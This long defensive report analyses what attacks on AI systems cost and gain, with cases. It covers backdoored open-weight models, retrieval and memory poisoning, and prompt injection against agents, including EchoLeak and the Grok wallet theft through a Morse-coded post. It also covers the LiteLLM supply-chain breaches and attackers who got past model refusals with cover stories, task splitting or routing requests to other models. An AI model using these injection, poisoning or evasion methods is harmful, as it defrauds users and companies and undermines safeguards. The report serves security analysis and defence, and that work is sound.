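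The effect may also fade. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

In this study, larger models kept less of the effect after instruction training, whereas Hu's larger models kept more, possibly because ordinary instruction data affects how a model compares products but rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. Attackers who use pretraining to change opinions may therefore achieve less for the same money than those who want a narrow, hidden behaviour.

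An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by rehearsing the attack. Graf's largest training run took nine hours on four servers. If each server had eight processors, that is about 288 processor-hours, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per processor-hour. But a rehearsal can't reveal a closed developer's filters, which may work very differently from Dolma's.

### Smaller datasets and altered models

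The number of poisoned examples also seems to matter more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result. The main difficulty is getting access to the data, since developers usually keep these datasets private. An attacker might have to bribe a contractor or get work as one.

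Altering an open-weight model and offering the copy to others is far easier. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, poisoned one in about an hour for under $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more precise demonstration with five open-weight models. Each added potentially malicious code whenever someone asked it to change a file in the Linux kernel, but behaved normally in every other test. Each backdoor took between 14 minutes and a few hours to make on one graphics processor.

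An altered copy of a model is easy to make but harder to deliver, and it is worth nothing to the attacker until a suitable victim installs it. Companies can avoid many such copies by downloading models directly from the original developer, but they may still train those models on someone else's data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft (2026) has published research towards a scanner that would look for backdoors in open-weight models.

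### Retrieved documents and memories

Retrieval removes most of the delay. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that in an experiment called PoisonedRAG, researchers added five malicious documents for each question they targeted, and the system gave their chosen answer more than 90% of the time. The attack depends on being able to add documents to the collection, which is easy if the assistant searches a public forum and much harder if it reads only a company's approved manuals.

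Businesses have already tried to poison assistants' memories to promote themselves. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts for doing this from 31 companies, including a security vendor and businesses in finance, health and law. The companies hid the prompts behind links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a link sent the person's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, so that it might recommend the company in later conversations.

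This was a mass attack. Free tools supplied the code, and a company could try the same trick on every visitor and several brands of assistant. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed a recommendation. It found that some methods no longer worked on its Copilot. Even a very low success rate could be profitable for a company that only has to install a website plugin.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

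The best-known suspected case of poisoning involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cited by Pulse-Z, found that the network's output had risen from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000. According to the AI Incident Database, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned in February 2025 that the network was probably writing for AI models rather than people. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers.

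*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, disputes that figure. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

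A larger audit also found little sign of a successful covert campaign. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 4.0% of Latvian ones. But Pravda accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

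Other studies found much higher rates of repetition. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. GDI, which studies disinformation, chose subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. The 70% figure also includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in 34%, still well above 5%.

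The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, while 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos also warns of false stories on credible-looking websites, which chatbots may treat as reliable sources.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together. One of GDI's questions concerned Russia's supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. GDI says the capture never happened, so mainstream outlets had no reason to report on it. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void and is the first to fill it. The audits show, however, that a chatbot can repeat such a story even if nobody has targeted that chatbot.

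They are also weak evidence of whether propaganda has changed the models themselves. Most of these answers came from systems that could search the web, so a false story published last week could appear in them without entering the training data. Wikipedia is one plausible route into training, since developers commonly train on it and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among its sources.

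The Pravda network is best classified as mass publishing, possibly with AI systems in mind. It copies existing material, and the same articles can reach search engines, human readers and every chatbot that searches the web. A campaign would become a custom attack if its operators studied how one assistant ranks sources and wrote pages for that assistant.

Blocking known sites may not help much. When GDI had Claude ignore 191 of them, they almost disappeared from its search results, but it still agreed with the false claims about as often (13 times out of 34, compared with 10 before). The test was too small to detect a modest change.

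### Artists and activists

Artists have a different reason to poison data. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to an image that can teach an image generator to confuse one object with another. An artist gains nothing directly from a broken model, but if enough people use such tools, developers may decide it is cheaper to pay for images than to collect them without permission.

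Some activists hope to make general chatbots useless, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, which warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Small research groups could suffer more than the intended targets because they have fewer people to clean their data. These are mass attacks on anyone who collects the poisoned material, and there is no public evidence that they have seriously damaged a leading commercial model.

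### Where custom poisoning would pay

An assistant that makes valuable decisions using an open website is probably the most attractive target. Suppose a hospital group's purchasing assistant reads a public review site, and a supplier would make $500,000 from a contract. If a successful attack with planted reviews would raise the supplier's chance of winning by ten percentage points, the target value is $50,000, assuming ordinary advertising would not help. An attack that costs $5,000 and has a 50% chance of success would then make an average profit of $20,000. The supplier would have less reason to target a general chatbot, because few of its users choose hospital equipment.

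A narrow model trained on a few public sources can also justify the effort, because the attacker knows where to publish, which raises *i*. For example, if an insurer trains a claims model on one public repair wiki, a dishonest repair firm can plant inflated prices there. The attacker's wait is also shorter if the company retrains every month. Souly's results suggest, however, that a small dataset doesn't make each poisoned example much more powerful.

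Models for less widely used languages may be vulnerable for a similar reason. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can more easily fill a large share of the available text in such a language. A state that wants to influence one country's voters might find this worthwhile even if nobody could make money from it.

Most attackers have better options than poisoning the training data of leading general-purpose models. A criminal who wants to take over a company's coding agent can hide instructions in a file the agent will read today, which makes a backdoor that might arrive next year much less valuable. A patient state could still prefer the backdoor, because it would remain in the model after the planted pages had disappeared.

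## Hijacking agents that hold money, code or private data

A criminal who hides instructions in a file that a company's coding agent will read usually wants access to whatever the company has connected the agent to, such as source code, passwords and payment accounts, and doesn't care how well the agent writes code. A mediocre model that can pay invoices is therefore a better target than a frontier model that can only search public websites.

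The model's ability still matters somewhat. A more capable agent can find and collect files faster once hijacked, though it may also be better at recognising a planted instruction. But a company can multiply an agent's value to thieves in a minute by connecting it to one more account, without changing the model.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. A system that lacks any one of these can't leak data in this way. An agent that can spend money is worth hijacking even if it has no private data, because the attacker can profit directly from the payment.

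### Counting what an agent can reach

To estimate *G*, the attacker's gain before subtracting substitutes, a defender can list every account, secret, code repository and payment power the agent can use, then estimate how much of each the attacker would keep:

*G* = *n* × (sum over everything the agent can reach of value × share the attacker keeps)

Here *n* is the number of organisations running the agent on which the same attack works.

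Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds, holds a key to a cloud computing account and can read customer records.

| What the agent can reach | Value | Share the attacker keeps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of refunds | $2,000 | 50% | $1,000 |
| Cloud computing, until the shop notices the bill | $3,000 | 10% | $300 |
| Customer records, as a ransom demand | $7,000 | 10% | $700 |

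The gains add up to $2,000, too little to justify a $20,000 custom attack on one shop. But if 1,000 shops rent the same agent from one supplier, and a working attack would succeed on a quarter of them, *G* is $500,000. Even with a one-in-five chance of developing a working attack, the attacker would gain $100,000 on average.

The true figure would probably be lower, because a small gang can't negotiate with 250 shops at once and a burst of strange refunds would alert the supplier. Still, a shop can't judge its risk from its own accounts alone. The shop controls the refund limit and the records the agent can read, but its risk also depends on how many other shops share the same weakness, which the supplier controls.

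Permission to change something can also be worth much more than permission to read it. Anyone can download public code, so permission to read it is worth nothing to a thief, but permission to publish a new version could give the thief access to every computer that installs it.

### From planted text to payoff

A prompt-injection attack on an agent has five steps, and knowledge of the particular product helps with all of them.

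| Step | What happens | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The attacker puts text in an email, web page, file or public post | Which material the agent reads |
| Reading | The agent takes in the text during an ordinary task | What would lead the agent to that item |
| Following | The agent treats the text as an instruction | Which filters screen incoming text |
| Acting | The agent uses one of its tools | Which tools it has, and when a person must approve |
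| Collecting | Money, data or access reaches the attacker | Which routes out are open |

Planting instructions for a coding agent can take very little research. Many of these agents look for instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, and Fadilpašić (2026) warns in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that they will read anything they find there. An attacker who knows this convention knows where to put text for every product that follows it.

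Attackers can gain by studying the later steps more closely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of reading the planted text and a 10% chance of following it once read. If it follows the text, it has a 50% chance of holding the necessary permission, and the attacker then has a 50% chance of collecting the gain. The whole attack works 1.25% of the time. An attacker who knows the product well might raise each 50% chance to 90%, and the attack would then work about 7.3% of the time, nearly six times as often, even though the attacker is no better at fooling the model.

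If a product is on general sale, an attacker can often gain this knowledge by buying a subscription and practising on a private copy, where the victim never sees the failed attempts. An internal assistant is harder to study from outside.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

| Case | Target | Effort | Number affected | Known loss | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Bypassing several defences, then one email | No known victims | None known | Researchers |
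| Malicious skills, early 2026 | OpenClaw users | Low, with the same add-ons on offer to everybody | Google gave no count | Google gave no figure | Attackers |
| LiteLLM package, March 2026 | Anyone installing the newest version | A chain of break-ins over five days | Over 119,000 downloads | No total from PyPI or Google | TeamPCP, a criminal group |
| Grok's crypto wallet, May 2026 | One wallet | A gifted token and a coded post | One wallet | $150,000 to $200,000, about 80% returned | An attacker |
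| LiteLLM's coding agents, October 2026 | LiteLLM's code, then anyone installing it | At least 11 days of access | About 49,000 downloads | No victim had confirmed a breach by October 26 | An unidentified attacker |

**EchoLeak** was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot can draw on a company's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending one crafted email. The recipient did not have to click on anything.

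The email was easy to send but hard to design, because it had to get past Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions and then a measure that removes links. Those bypasses were specific to Microsoft's product, so this would have been a custom attack if criminals had used it. However, it could have worked on many companies that used Copilot.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison noted in June that the fix had rolled out. A criminal who found it at the same time as Aim Labs might have had five months to use it, compared with the two weeks assumed earlier for a jailbreak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use and said customers did not need to install a fix.

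**The theft from Grok's wallet** involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr. Bankr carries out cryptocurrency trades that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok's account. Bankr's founder said that nobody at Grok's developer administered the wallet.

The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer tools, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker then posted a Morse code message to Grok. Grok reportedly decoded it and published the result, an instruction to Bankr's bot to send three billion DRB tokens to the attacker. The bot treated this as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

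CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* estimates the stolen funds at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar range. Bankr said that 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing DRB holders said the attacker offered to return them only after the community had discovered his personal details. If he kept the other 20%, he gained about $31,000 to $40,000, so the risk of identification removed most of the attack's profit.

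The theft took hardly any money or computing, but it required detailed knowledge of Bankr. The attacker had to know that the wallet existed, which token would unlock it and what kind of command the bot would accept. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but CryptoSlate reports that the developers failed to carry the rule over when they rewrote the software. The wallet became easy to rob even though Grok's own resistance to attack had not changed.

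The attacks on LiteLLM didn't rely on prompt injection. LiteLLM is a free software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies, so developers often run it on machines that hold keys to those services. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026).

The March attack was part of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy, a security scanner that attackers compromised on March 19, through JavaScript packages and through tools made by the security company Checkmarx. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the attackers also compromised Checkmarx's extensions for the code editor VS Code on March 23. Malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared the next day.

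The tampered versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that malware in such campaigns steals passwords and keys from developers' computers, and that attackers use some of those keys to tamper with more packages. In this campaign, a key stolen in the Trivy attack gave them access to LiteLLM.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the package. LiteLLM's executives put the exposure at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). PyPI's duration is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the repository and published a timeline. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also mentions 434,000 software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated summary, so its totals need more caution.

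Google Threat Intelligence Group found that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups. TeamPCP could then specialise in breaking into software and leave those groups to negotiate with victims. Australian police later charged two alleged TeamPCP members.

**The October attack** began with LiteLLM's own coding agents, which proposed changes to the company's code through an experimental platform. To allow this, someone had given the platform an access token belonging to the owner of the whole GitHub organisation where LiteLLM keeps its code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker obtained the token.

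On May 27 the company accidentally published the platform's master key. It soon removed the file but never cancelled the key, which the attacker used on October 10 to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The agents only needed to propose changes, but this token gave the attacker control of every repository, regardless of how well the agents could program.

The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers and quietly tried to change the release process. When the approval rules blocked the change, the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off. Releases usually also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

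The malicious version came out on October 21. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the version was downloaded 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense, a practice known as "LLMjacking". Jensen and Wang also found that, inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker had mainly looked for keys to AI services.

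### One company's agent or a component that thousands share

An attacker who hijacks one company's agent has to recoup the whole cost of the attack from that company, while one who tampers with a shared component can recoup it from everyone who installs the component. The October attack was custom work, since many of its steps were useful only against LiteLLM, but the resulting malware spread like a mass attack.

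If one person worked on the October attack for eight hours a day between October 10 and 21, 11 days of labour at $200 an hour would cost $17,600, or about 36 cents per download. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems that installed the package repeatedly. If one in 50 represented a separate organisation, the cost would be about $18 for each of 980 organisations.

Stolen keys worth an average of $100 at each of 980 organisations would then bring in $98,000. Nobody would spend 11 days attacking one small company for $100, but that company can still lose its keys in an attack made profitable by the other 979. A low target value protects a company from attackers who pick targets individually, but not from malware in a component it uses.

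Popular components also have many people watching them. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload and 13 reports in total. But PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version, so even a short attack reached many machines.

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new versions. Both malicious releases disappeared within three hours, so an organisation that waited three days would not have counted towards *n*, the number of targets on which the attack works. Waiting also delays security fixes unless they are exempt. LiteLLM said the October attack did not affect customers using its private enterprise release, so users of the same product can face different risks.

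AI developers' own packages are targets too. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes an attack in May that put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's package for using its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it didn't use that package. Few companies are likely to know every component their AI tools depend on, so they may not learn that they share a weakness until an attack has begun.

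### How often injection works

One of the best recent measurements is OpenAI's test with attacks from prize contests. Within 15 attempts, the attacks hijacked GPT-6 Astra about 8.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, *p*, the figure for GPT-6 Astra would imply

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.085

which makes *p* about 0.6%. For GPT-5.6 Sol it would be about 2.1%. An attacker would then need roughly 117 attempts for an even chance of hijacking GPT-6 Astra, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

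The attempts probably weren't independent. At the opposite extreme, attacks might succeed almost every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest. Repeated attempts would then be useless against most agents, but an attacker who discovered a weak arrangement of tools and permissions could exploit it at every organisation that used it. Either pattern could produce the same average success rate. OpenAI also reused existing attacks, and an attacker who adapted them to one product might do better.

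Even so, the difference between the models could change an attacker's decision. The accounting agent from the earlier example had a target value of $65,000. An attacker could spend up to $17,550 on the 15 attempts at a success rate of 27%, but only about $5,500 at 8.5%. If the company responded to the safer model by doubling the agent's payment limit, the target value would rise to $125,000, and the attacker could spend up to about $10,600.

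Testing the model alone would probably not have revealed the weakness behind the Bankr theft, because Grok only had to translate a message and publish the answer, which is ordinary behaviour for a chatbot. The expensive mistake was letting another system spend money based on that answer.

### Attacks in use

Prompt injection against agents can reasonably be treated as mainly a research finding. Researchers discovered EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it without any sign of an attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, including the browser agent Claude for Chrome. The attackers behind both LiteLLM incidents succeeded with stolen keys, so they didn't need to trick a model.

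That fits Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding that attackers were targeting the software around frontier models. An attacker who can find an agent's access token in a public file has no need to craft a prompt injection.

But attackers have started using injection too. The theft from Grok's wallet in May was a deliberate attack on a particular system and involved real money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools for use against agents.

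The websites and tools are good evidence that criminals are trying to hijack agents, but weak evidence that they succeed. Hidden text costs almost nothing to add to a page. If a page costs $20 to set up and one successful payment brings in $200, the attacker breaks even when one page in ten works once. These pages are mass attacks, like the hidden prompts with which companies planted favourable memories in assistants.

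The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports treating injection as a real criminal method, especially against agents that can make payments. For coding agents, stolen credentials and tampered packages have a stronger record than injection of reaching many victims. Attacks on office assistants are harder to judge, because an assistant that sends a confidential file to an outsider may leave only a log entry that nobody reads, whereas a cryptocurrency theft leaves a public transaction.

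## Checking the estimates against observed attacks

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish threat intelligence reports on attackers they have observed. A defender can use these reports to test a ranking of AI systems, but should first write down what the ranking predicts, because almost any incident can seem to fit afterwards. If the estimates so far are right, we would expect attackers to use low-effort methods on models that have good substitutes, and to put more effort into agents and suppliers that hold keys or money and into models that nobody else can match.

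For each case, the defender should record the AI system, the attacker, the method, any signs of custom work, the result and who reported it. Signs of custom work include software written for one product and repeated testing of its safeguards. The table does this for five cases. They come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the November 2025 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group series, and the September 2026 report in which Anthropic also described distillation campaigns.

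| Attacker | AI system | Method | Signs of custom work | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Claude Code | Posed as security testers and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks | A framework built around Claude Code | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Anthropic |
| China-linked group, 2025 | Gemini | Claimed to be in a hacking competition | None, since one excuse served for many requests | Advice on exploiting systems | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
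| Russian-speaking malware developer, 2025 | ChatGPT | Asked for harmless-looking pieces of code | None against ChatGPT | Usable components, but no direct help with malware | OpenAI |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | Claude | Used other customers' stolen keys | A scanner that found exposed keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| Russian-speaking criminal, 2026 | AI companies' own systems | Planted instructions that made a testing system hand over its keys | One method, slightly adapted for about 30 companies | Keys stolen, but no access to the unreleased model the attacker wanted | Anthropic |

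The record should also note that the hacktivist wrote custom software to find keys, not to get past Claude's refusals, so the case provides little evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes.

### What most reported activity looks like

The companies don't publish the share of misuse that involves custom work. Their descriptions suggest that ordinary misuse is the most common, that simple role-play and stolen or resold access appear often, and that custom engineering aimed at a model's safeguards is rare.

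OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. It found that attackers mostly added AI to their existing methods, and that its models refused openly malicious requests. Many other requests fell into a "gray zone", such as translating a text or modifying code, where the same prompt could come from a criminal or an ordinary programmer. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mainly cover scams and covert influence campaigns, which can do harm even if the model never gives a forbidden answer.

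An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, so the studio did not need a jailbreak.

The China-linked group in the table asked Gemini to identify flaws in a compromised system. When Gemini refused, the group said it was taking part in a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. The group then reused the excuse for phishing and other attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw Iranian state hackers pose as students working on a final project. By May 2026, it had still seen no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models.

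Anthropic describes much more custom engineering than OpenAI does, partly because it picks notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". Its latest report also covers a later period than OpenAI's October 2025 report, and Claude Code can carry out an attack rather than only advise on one. The difference between the companies' reports is therefore poor evidence that attackers prefer Claude.

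Microsoft can see attacks that a model developer would miss, because it also runs email and security products. It found a mass attack when it counted hidden memory prompts, as described earlier. That count covered a fixed 60 days, so it's a better guide to frequency than a selection of striking cases.

### The November 2025 espionage case

The clearest example of custom work to misuse a deployed model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

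The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Operators chose the targets, and the framework divided each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. It connected these copies to a web browser, code-analysis tools and machines that could run commands, and kept track of progress between sessions. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. According to Anthropic, the operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

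The operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the attack into jobs that each looked innocent by itself. Their cover story was no more sophisticated than those that worked on Gemini, so most of the custom effort probably went into the framework.

The group could perhaps have moved much of that framework to another model, since the framework used an open standard for connecting models to tools and relied mostly on open-source hacking software. The group could also reuse it on every victim. If it cost $300,000 to build, an invented figure, the cost would be $10,000 for each of 30 targets. An attack can therefore be custom-built for one AI system and still cost fairly little per victim.

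Anthropic says that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person therefore accounted for 3% to 4% of the time spent on that task. Neither percentage measures how much the human decisions mattered, and the example leaves out the time spent building the framework. Claude also made the operators' work harder by inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work.

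The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports complaints that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

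Others accepted part of the account. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the attack looked like a "hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the claims were probably overstated but found several details believable, including the splitting of tasks and the small number of successful break-ins.

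The missing traces are a serious weakness, because outsiders can't confirm who the attackers or victims were. Anthropic also corrected its public summary a day after publication, changing thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The dispute over autonomy matters less for predicting targets, because even if Claude did only half the work, the group had invested in a system for using one developer's agent.

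The Grugq, a security researcher, asked in The Stack why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Claude Code may have outperformed the alternatives by enough to justify the risk of detection, or the hackers may have used a tool they already knew.

### Comparable campaigns in 2026

Later cases make the general pattern more believable. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The group directed this extensive custom work at security products and victims, not at Claude's safeguards.

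This time Anthropic published technical traces. It also noted that Microsoft had described the operation's hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the hotel attacks took place, but not Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude contributed.

A Chinese-speaking team, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. It had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so defenders should be careful about inferring a large budget from an ambitious attack.

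Anthropic found that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Free frameworks such as PentAGI now provide much of the software that the Chinese state group had to build in 2025, so an estimate of attack cost based on that case would be too high for attackers who use them.

### Stolen keys, resellers and underground services

Many attackers need an account more than a new jailbreak. An API key lets a program use a model, and the key's owner is billed for that use. Anthropic points out that an attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing and hide their identity, since the activity appears to come from the owner. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

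State groups do this too. Russian military hackers used malware that prompted Qwen, an open-weight model, to write commands for collecting documents from Ukrainian computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the malware used stolen credentials to reach Qwen through a hosting service. The hackers could have downloaded the model for free, but would then have needed their own machine to run it.

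Attackers can also get accounts by abusing free trials. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try a public script that signs up for premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another group used a relay that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which spreads the cost and makes each ban less disruptive.

Resellers sell access to people who can't or won't open their own accounts, though customers may not get what they pay for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins, which it sold to other resellers.

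Some platforms switch to another model when one refuses a request. Anthropic investigated a service for life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. Some of these scientists worked on making viruses more dangerous, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. After Claude's filters blocked some requests, the service's developer routed such requests to more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if any of these requests reached Claude. The developer could have looked for a jailbreak, but switching models was easier. This is good evidence for lowering a system's estimated target value when substitutes are available.

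Underground services such as Xanthorox sell access to commercial models to less skilled customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that these services often offer a free version with adverts and charge for extras such as image generation or API access, but it doesn't give amounts. Mitchell found that stolen AI accounts more than doubled in price, which is useful for following the trend but doesn't give the price itself.

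The dollar figures in these reports mostly concern other goods. Anthropic says the criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model had previously sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. That was an asking price, but it suggests this attacker had lucrative alternatives and still chose to pursue AI companies. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had broken into and extorted.

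A stolen key doesn't stop a model from refusing, so it saves an attacker only part of the cost of a jailbreak. In the earlier example of account bans, each useful answer cost about $2.50. If stolen keys eliminated the fees and cost $5 each to replace, instead of $30 for a new account, that would fall to about $1.70. If the attacker kept paying for accounts but replaced the $1,200 jailbreak with a free excuse that worked on half of requests, it would fall to $1.30. Doing both would lower the cost to 20 cents. A custom jailbreak is therefore worth developing only for requests on which such excuses fail.

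### What the reports leave out

Companies mostly report what they detect on their own systems. Customers can sometimes arrange for a provider not to keep their conversations, and the life-science service used such an arrangement to hide its requests from Anthropic. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines are almost invisible. Investigators learned about the Russian malware because they had a copy of it. In another case, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from the style of an exploit that criminals had developed it with AI, but could say only that the model probably wasn't Gemini.

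Careless attackers are easier to catch. The Iranian hackers who posed as students pasted in a script that revealed their server's address and encryption key. A group with a custom jailbreak would probably make fewer mistakes, so the reports may understate how much custom work attackers do. Anthropic's preference for reporting notable cases has the opposite effect.

Victims often have reasons not to report an attack, especially if it exposed customer data, and many may not know that AI was involved. Reports from different companies can also describe the same attacker under different names, so a defender should count attackers or campaigns rather than reports.

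The companies also stand to gain from what they publish. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it accuses of distillation, and its accounts of dangerous misuse can support the regulations it favours. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it. These claims may all be true, but defenders should give them more weight when a competitor, victim or independent investigator confirms them.

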